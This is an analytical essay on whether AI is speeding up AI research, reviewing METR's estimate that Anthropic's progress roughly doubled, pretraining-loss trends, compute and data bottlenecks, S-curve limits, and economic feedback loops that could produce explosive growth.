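One can also ask directly whether the models are improving faster. The closest look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR devoted the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to work inside the company. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no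 payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
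|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Trend in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

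METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps contributing the same amount, doubling the total requires tripling the contribution from algorithms.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Outsiders can do little to check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Globaia reports that METR itself says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

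The result also covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to score, and these scores can overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*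 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, goes further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic has passed the point its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. At that point, progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

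A doubled pace is not enough to show self-sustaining acceleration. The condition for that assumes outside inputs stay fixed, and Anthropic's have grown. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even a feedback loop well below the threshold could produce a doubling if enough chips and people were added at the same time.

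### Other explanations for the doubling

Training compute is only part of a company's compute. Much of the rest runs experiments, and METR's statement does not cover that part. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

*software progress* ∝ *labour*^0.55 × *research compute*^0.45

If AI doubles what the researchers can do, the company has a strong incentive to double research compute too, since otherwise a shortage of chips will delay work on new ideas. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, and AI directly contributes 55 percent of that. Applying this share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration directly to AI. Without the extra compute, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double progress.

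Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from the incentive rather than measuring it. Total compute spending is not enough evidence either, because it includes the cost of serving customers and because an acceleration requires research compute to have grown faster than it used to. The argument also depends on extra compute getting no more expensive as a research team takes more of it. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, AI would get the full 80 percent only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

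If Tadepalli is right, there is still a feedback loop, because AI is the reason the company wants more research compute. But nearly half of that loop depends on the company's budget, and that part can continue only as long as the company can keep buying chips at an increasing rate.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation that doesn't involve AI helping with research. According to nostalgebraist, the industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. The speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing like it until late 2025,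 when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so the industry is not moving at four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 speed-up, since they were not good enough yet. The writer suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

This explanation fits two of METR's own results. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when Anthropic's trend changed. It also found a smaller change after October 2025 when it included all developers, as one would expect if the industry's leading edge had already sped up in 2024. The explanation is harder to reconcile with METR's 80 percent, but the evidence for that number is largely redacted. If Anthropic benefited late from reinforcement learning, its pace in 2027 should stay at about its new level, whereas strong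 feedback should keep raising it.

The data could reflect both a one-time jump and a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump with Claude Mythos Preview, an especially large model from spring 2026, fits quite well if the later trend is also 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. The jump would be a level effect and the steeper trend a growth effect, but with so few models it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The post also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher's preferred explanation appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

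In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who co-wrote the estimates of *r* between 0.5 and 2, considers what the assessment implies for each link in the loop. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he used to believe, but he has changed his mind less about whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute. A doubling of the pace of progress counts against the extreme view that labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but not against the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson also points out that a lower estimate for one link implies a higher estimate for another. Someone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to conclude that progress responds more strongly to research effort than expected, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up a lot. Tadepalli argues that experimental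 compute did. Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

### What pretraining loss adds

Benchmarks change as models improve, so a measure that stays the same for years would be valuable. OpenAI published one in November 2026. It measured the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same held-out portion of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

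Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The bend in METR's chart may reflect OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The bend occurs at just that point. gw treats catch-up as the null hypothesis, which any account involving AI-driven research must improve on.

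Under crude assumptions, a delay in pretraining progress could explain most of the sevenfold figure without any help from AI, because a stall makes the old trend look too slow and the new one too fast. At 0.022 a year, loss fell by 0.088 over the four years from 2022 through 2025. If all of that fall came in the two years when pretraining was going well, the normal pace was 0.044 a year, and the two stalled years left a backlog of 0.088. Releasing that backlog within a year, on top of that year's normal progress, would lower loss by 0.132, compared with the observed rate of 0.156 a year.

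Loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks with its trend while the ECI does not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before answering. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next word without improving as much at long tasks.

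Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, partly in response to OpenAI's suggestion that companies use loss to decide when to slow down. This curve also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the stage after pretraining, when models learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems and write code. A loss curve therefore cannot confirm or refute nostalgebraist's explanation, which is about that stage.

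### Can AI supply the ideas?

A company can greatly speed up its research by giving its researchers faster programmers. The evidence is mixed on whether AI can also do the rest of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise test results that Anthropic and OpenAI published alongside Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Benchmark questions also differ from the problems that arise when training a real language model.

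The paper also cites two studies of AI's ability to do research. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research received high ratings relative to human ones. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research and found a range of weaknesses, both in taste (knowing which ideas are worth trying) and in execution.

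Four attempts are a small sample, and much stronger models have appeared since. Still, the weakness in taste is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR. One of them, quoted in Barlark, described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Ideas would then be one limit on the pace of research. If coding took three quarters of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to zero, research would go four times as fast, and further improvements in coding would not speed it up any more.

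But research judgement may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Claude models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step in someone else's project is easier than inventing a method, but it is part of the same skill.

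This is consistent with a doubled pace, since the feedback loop can strengthen while people still supply the ideas. But it makes it harder to assume that the gain per ECI point will keep rising until it passes 15 percent.

### What a year or two of data can show

Recent data now provide good evidence that AI is helping to improve AI, and they allow a rough estimate of how strong this feedback loop is today. They are far worse at showing which side of the threshold the loop is on, and the long-run outcome depends heavily on that.

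In the growth model with research effort fixed, efficiency grows 2.6-fold in the first year if total feedback is 0.9 and 2.9-fold if it is 1.1. Over that year, the growth rate falls by 9 percent in the first case and rises by 11 percent in the second. METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic's pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to detect a difference of that size. After ten years, efficiency has grown about 1,000-fold in the first case and has reached infinity in the second. The comparison also assumes that outside inputs stay fixed, and no leading company wants to hold them fixed to test this.

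In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* began to report how much of its AI research AI performs and how it allocates its compute. A series of such figures could show whether research compute grew faster, as Tadepalli supposes. A second doubling of the pace, with steady growth in staff and compute, would be much stronger evidence of feedback than the first.

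Even then, the data would show how strong the loop is now, but the claim about effects over centuries depends on how that strength changes. A doubled pace that ended after ten years would leave only a level effect. A slow weakening of the loop would also be hard to detect. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold over 43 years, or between 6 and 7 percent a year, and a decline of that size would not be visible in two years of ECI scores.

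## Where improvement in AI could level off

Research can slow down as ideas get harder to find. AI research also requires computers to test ideas, data to train models, and a way to fit each improvement into a system with many other parts. Limits on any one of these could cause AI capability to level off, even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Researchers with few chips can choose their experiments more carefully, but they still need chips to run them. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. If σ is above 1, adding more of one input can raise output without limit even when the other is fixed, but if σ is below 1, the fixed input puts a ceiling on output.

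Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this to calculate a maximum speed for software progress on fixed hardware. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the maximum is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's pace.

| σ | Maximum pace of software progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
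| 1 or more | no limit |

Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up somewhere between 2-fold and 100-fold.

It is unclear whether AI research is like the wider economy. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted heavily towards compute. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

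The second calculation counts only experiments close in size to the largest models a company trains, instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept spending more on experiments anyway, which suggests they had no good alternative. This gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

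So the same data are compatible with either no limit or no speed-up at all. Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, because calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89.

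Forethought gives several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research than in factories. Some resemble Ho and Whitfill's doubts about growth models, since the economic estimates come from far smaller changes in inputs and don't account for smarter workers. The most persuasive is that AI progress hasn't slowed, as it should have if it depended on the number of large experiments. The world can run fewer of these than it could ten years ago, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute.

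This counts against a σ near zero, but it doesn't show that labour can replace compute indefinitely. Forethought concludes that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion at the start but could well block it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

There is now some direct evidence that better judgement saves compute. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert on each task (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

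For leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months over both periods. Recent models therefore reach a given result much faster, but their final results have not improved to match.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Compute may also limit the gains from better algorithms. One influential estimate is that algorithmic efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than twofold, and all those tested reduced it by less than tenfold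 together.

They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it and underlies modern language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a weak level of performance and 29 times less to reach a stronger one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives it an advantage of about 350 times. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data together account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

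On this account, much of what looked like progress in algorithms was a return on buying more chips. For someone with a small fixed budget, progress over the same period might have been only about 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *T* is training compute:

*capability* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100 and algorithmic efficiency *A* rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If *A* then rises to a million, capability stays at 10,000 until someone adds compute, so an AI system could keep discovering better algorithms without becoming more capable.

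A shortage of compute could also hide good ideas, since a method that works well only at large scale may look useless in a small test. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson treats whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key question.

But the past may be a poor guide to progress if compute is fixed. Researchers kept getting more chips, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply, whether human or AI, might instead find algorithms that make better use of small training runs. The historical estimate is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude of compute. They also left out reasoning models and reinforcement learning,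 which drove much of the progress after 2023.

### How much progress comes from data

In a different experiment, most of the efficiency gain came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published language-model recipes with public collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on these combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

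The training text available in 2019 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers had trained programs to pick out the most useful text. This kind of progress is limited because there is no second internet to scrape, and filtering a fixed body of text can only improve it so much. Patel and Han think that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data, meaning text that AI generates, turned out to be a poor substitute. They didn't test this and have no particular reason to expect it.

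The 12-fold figure may not hold for the largest models. Careful selection of training text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also point out that much research on models made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones, and was never meant to save compute.

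The feedback loop could still be strong even if data plays a large role in AI progress. Ways of choosing training text are easy to test by experiment, so automated researchers might be good at finding better ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering this text to give a one-time gain. They think the supply of data for later stages of training is easier to expand, with AI helping to build the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning.

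### When one component holds back the rest

Take the earlier example of two training steps, of which AI can improve only one. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their efficiencies, the compute costs add up, so overall efficiency *A* satisfies

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Start with both at 2, which gives an *A* of 1, and let AI improve only the second step.

| *A*₂ | Overall efficiency *A* | Share of compute used by the second step |
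|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33 percent |
| 20 | 1.82 | 9 percent |
| 200 | 1.98 | 1 percent |
| 2,000 | 1.998 | 0.1 percent |

A thousandfold gain in the second step's compute efficiency doesn't quite double the efficiency of the whole process. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain, because after that the second step uses so little compute that hardly any is left to save.

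The last column is also the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second step, so it affects the strength of the feedback loop. In the earlier example, self-feedback of 0.5 and an AI loop of 0.6 added up to 1.1, enough for acceleration. If the AI loop runs through the second step, its contribution drops from 0.6 to about 0.1 by the time *A*₂ reaches 20, and the total falls to 0.6. The result is a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

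The stall ends if AI learns to improve the other step. With *A*₂ at 2,000, raising *A*₁ from 2 to 200 raises overall efficiency from 2 to about 182. If *A*₂ had stayed at 2, the same improvement would have raised overall efficiency only from 1 to 1.98. Gains in *A*₂ that had little effect during the stall make the later improvement in *A*₁ much more effective, so a large jump can immediately follow a long stall.

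Some components can't produce such a jump because they are already near a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel uses 50 percent of what the chip can do, nobody can improve it more than twofold.

The same problem arises for the tasks that make up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. Better technology produces more AI research per chip and also shrinks the human-only share of tasks. Only the second effect reduces the bottleneck, because extra AI labour can't do the human-only tasks. If each 1 percent gain in technology shrinks that share by half a percent, a hundredfold gain reduces it to a tenth of its original size. The model leaves out another bottleneck, shortages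 of compute for experiments.

### Checkable tasks and broad ability

AI could keep improving at finding better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, while the broad capability that matters to the rest of the economy levels off. This could happen if broad tasks need data that nobody has collected.

Improvement in AI is most likely to level off on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training that rewards answers a program can verify. He argues that this progress doesn't show that models are improving at everything else they would need to improve themselves. In a study he describes, agents were given research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents built the necessary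 software but failed at the research, partly because they kept following approaches that clearly hadn't worked.

Spending more on agents doesn't reliably fix this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than people's did. METR (2026) thinks agents may be able to solve textbook problems but not improve algorithms that experts have already heavily optimised.

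Jaffe and Sherburn tested the role of checking more directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks, so models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress. The compute multiplier of one leading model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that the gap between results with visible and hidden scoring is widening.

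None of the 540 final submissions by AI models contained a structural component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined existing methods and only 8 percent substantially modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. The result is better evidence about this kind of task than about a permanent difference between AI and people.

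A lasting split between narrow and broad capability would considerably weaken the case that AI's long-run effects could be far larger than its near-term ones. But the split might not last, because a narrow system might discover, say, an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with tasks that are hard to check.

### Problems that intelligence barely helps with

More intelligence may also bring smaller and smaller gains because of the nature of the problems. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate (about ten doublings) would extend a useful forecast by only 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. Errors in a weather forecast still grow even though an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a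 famous question about the equations of fluid flow (gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative).

Some computing problems behave similarly. If the time needed for an exact solution doubles with each added item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. Mathematicians have proved that, in the worst case, the time needed to find perfect chess moves grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever method is used.

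Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. A trial that follows patients for four years takes four years, no matter who designs it. If a project consists of six years of thinking and four of waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

AI research has a measurable example of such a limit. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Each score depends partly on luck, so they repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate the smallest average error any predictor could achieve. That error is 0.21 on their scale, compared with 0.61 for guessing the previous score. Models have closed about half of the gap between the two and would close 90 percent of it by late 2030 if the trend continues, after which a better predictor could reduce the error only slightly.

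The usual reply is that these limits apply to particular tasks and leave room for large gains in others. Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, and a delivery company gets nearly all the benefit from a route within 1 percent of the best. It may never be possible to forecast the rain on a given day next year, but people can still develop crops that survive a drought. Better judgement also helps with slow experiments. If it raises the success rate of medical trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials produces five times as many treatments.

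This reply is convincing against the idea that chaos or computational hardness sets one general ceiling on what AI can do. It is weaker evidence that the remaining gains are enormous, because nobody has a good estimate of how much valuable work depends on the tasks these limits constrain. Waiting for trials to finish matters less over long periods, since 50 four-year trials can run one after another in two centuries.

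### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the process has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 percent of its original value. At 10 percent of the ceiling it is 90 percent, and it doesn't fall to half until the midpoint.

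The table compares exponential growth, with one doubling a year, with two S-curves that start out almost identically.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

Although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other, the curves differ by only about 3 percent after five years, much less than the error in most measures of AI capability. By year ten, only the curve with the lower ceiling is visibly leveling off.

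*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows how easily an S-curve fits real data. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time, and had concluded that time horizons were growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 models released up to November 2025 and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had much smaller errors than METR's exponential, but the comparison means little because the two methods minimise different kinds of error. Ge and colleagues present the result as a sign of how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own.

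Other measures have since suggested that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, driven by reasoning models, and METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. A midpoint in mid-2025 now looks wrong, though there could still be a ceiling.

Their second, more useful model treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. When the first flattens, the second can keep the total growing, so a series of separate advances can look like a single exponential. The fitted curve for basic models reaches its midpoint in November 2024, and the one for reasoning in June 2026. If capability does grow this way, continued growth depends on new breakthroughs arriving in time, and anyone who extends the overall curve is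 assuming that they will.

### A stall is not a ceiling

OpenAI's pretraining loss looked nearly flat before the bend that Cotra and Denain found, but within months it was clear that the method had not reached its limit. A measure can also flatten because it has a maximum, as when test scores approach 100 percent.

Over two centuries, whether AI's contribution to growth stops temporarily or permanently matters more than most of the quantities in this debate. In the slow version of the claim, AI adds half a percentage point to 2 percent growth. If that contribution stops after ten years and resumes 50 years later, the economy in year 200 is still about 2.1 times the baseline, compared with 2.7 times without the stall. If it never resumes, the economy stays about 5 percent above the baseline.

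Most of the obstacles in AI research look temporary. A slow component holds back the rest until someone improves it, and scarce data limits progress until someone finds a substitute, though neither is guaranteed. Chaos and exponential difficulty impose permanent limits, but only on particular tasks. A shortage of compute lasts until the supply of chips catches up with demand, which depends on how much of its output the economy can put into making more chips.

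## How AI could expand the economy that produces it

The stock of chips is fixed only over short periods. Over years, it depends on how much money goes into making more of them, and AI can raise that amount. This creates a second feedback loop, slower than the one inside AI research:

1. Better AI raises output. Firms produce more with the same staff, and AI companies earn more revenue.
2. Part of the extra income pays for chips, power stations, data and eventually robots.
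3. The new equipment trains and runs more AI, which raises output again.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop can apply to the whole economy or a single company. A company with growing revenue can buy more chips without much affecting their price, so its loop can run while AI has no visible effect on national output. But no company can grow faster than the economy for long, so effects over centuries depend on the economy-wide loop.

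### When machines can do all the work

Economists call machines, buildings and other produced equipment capital. Adding capital alone has never kept an economy growing, because people have to operate it. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of capital, which produces one unit of output a year. It saves 30 percent of its output to build more capital, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, so capital at first grows by 25 percent a year. If the number of workers stays the same, each new machine has less labour to work with and adds less output, while more machines wear out each year and need replacing. If output grows with the cube root of capital, as a common formula assumes, growth stops once capital is 15 times its starting level and output only 2.4 times. Further growth requires better technology or more workers.

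Now suppose machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and both grow at the rate

*growth* = *saving rate* × *output per unit of capital* − *depreciation*

where depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. With saving at 30 percent and depreciation at 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
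|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 percent | never |
| 1/3 | 5 percent | 14 years |
| 1/2 | 10 percent | 7 years |
| 1 | 25 percent | 3 years |

The economy in the example now keeps growing at 25 percent a year. After 20 years it is 87 times its original size, instead of levelling off at 2.4 times. This growth sustains itself without new inventions or extra people, but it would accelerate only if technology also raised output per unit of capital.

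This is the simplest model reviewed in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). The result holds even if machines replace people imperfectly, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. It is currently at or below 1. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if nobody automated research.

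People might save less as they get richer, but higher growth raises the return on saving. In the standard model of saving, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to prevent advances in technology from accelerating growth.

Land and other natural resources are a more serious problem. If a resource in fixed supply keeps earning 5 percent of all income, growth again requires better technology, but the economy gets much more out of each improvement. In the long run, technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives 20 percent growth, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital earns a third of income and labour the rest. If the economy can't easily substitute other inputs for the resource, its share of income will rise and growth will eventually slow. (The limits on energy are a separate question.)

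The grant-maker Open Philanthropy argues that AI able to replace human labour would restore an older feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI would restore it because an economy can use its output to build chips and robots much faster than it can raise children to adulthood.

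Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't require cheap robots. If machines that can do every job are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Suppose such a machine costs 50 times as much as the worker it replaces and never gets cheaper. If wages grow 2 percent a year, it becomes profitable after about 200 years. This is one of the better arguments for very large long-run effects because it doesn't depend on fast progress in AI. But it assumes that wages keep rising until then, and it doesn't show that the machines are possible.

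Automating research without automating production would probably do less. Trammell and Korinek take *r*, the return to research, to be about 1/3 for the whole economy, well below the estimates for AI software. At that value, automating research can't sustain growth if the population is constant. If the population grows, automating research raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half.

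The temporary effect could still be large. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale could help robots that automate production arrive sooner.

None of this is visible in economic data yet. Growth is not rising, and information technology is not rapidly taking over the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek point out that an acceleration starting in research would give little warning in such data, so the lack of signs doesn't rule one out. But without them, the case for the larger loop rests on models.

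### Why several weak loops can be enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.5 percent through better software, 0.3 percent through better chips and 0.3 percent through a larger economy. Each loop would fade out on its own. But the software loop doubles any gain that comes from elsewhere, because 1 percent grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2 percent. The chip and economic loops return 0.6 percent for every 1 percent, so those 2 percent produce another 1.2 percent, which is more than the original gain,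 and progress accelerates. Adding the three returns leads to the same conclusion, because their sum is 1.1, which is above 1. Without the economic loop the sum would be 0.8, and progress would slow down.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite.

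The 5 percent is less surprising if *r* is about 1, because software research would then be near the threshold by itself, and a little feedback from other sectors would be enough to cross it. If *r* is 0.5, those sectors would have to supply as much feedback as software does. The simulation's result is therefore no more certain than the estimates of *r*, which range from 0.5 to 2.

It also seems to conflict with Jones's view that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. So they disagree largely about how quickly AI will take over the last and hardest tasks, which neither model can predict.

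Adding up the loops' strengths shows whether progress accelerates, but not how soon. A company can adopt a better algorithm within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. If the total exceeds 1 only because of the economic loop, construction time delays the acceleration.

Every economic loop also depends on how much AI capability raises output. If it has no effect, those loops contribute nothing, however many chips a richer economy could buy. We have little direct evidence on the size of this effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. That is far too little to make the larger loop strong today, although executives are not especially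 good at predicting what AI will be able to do.

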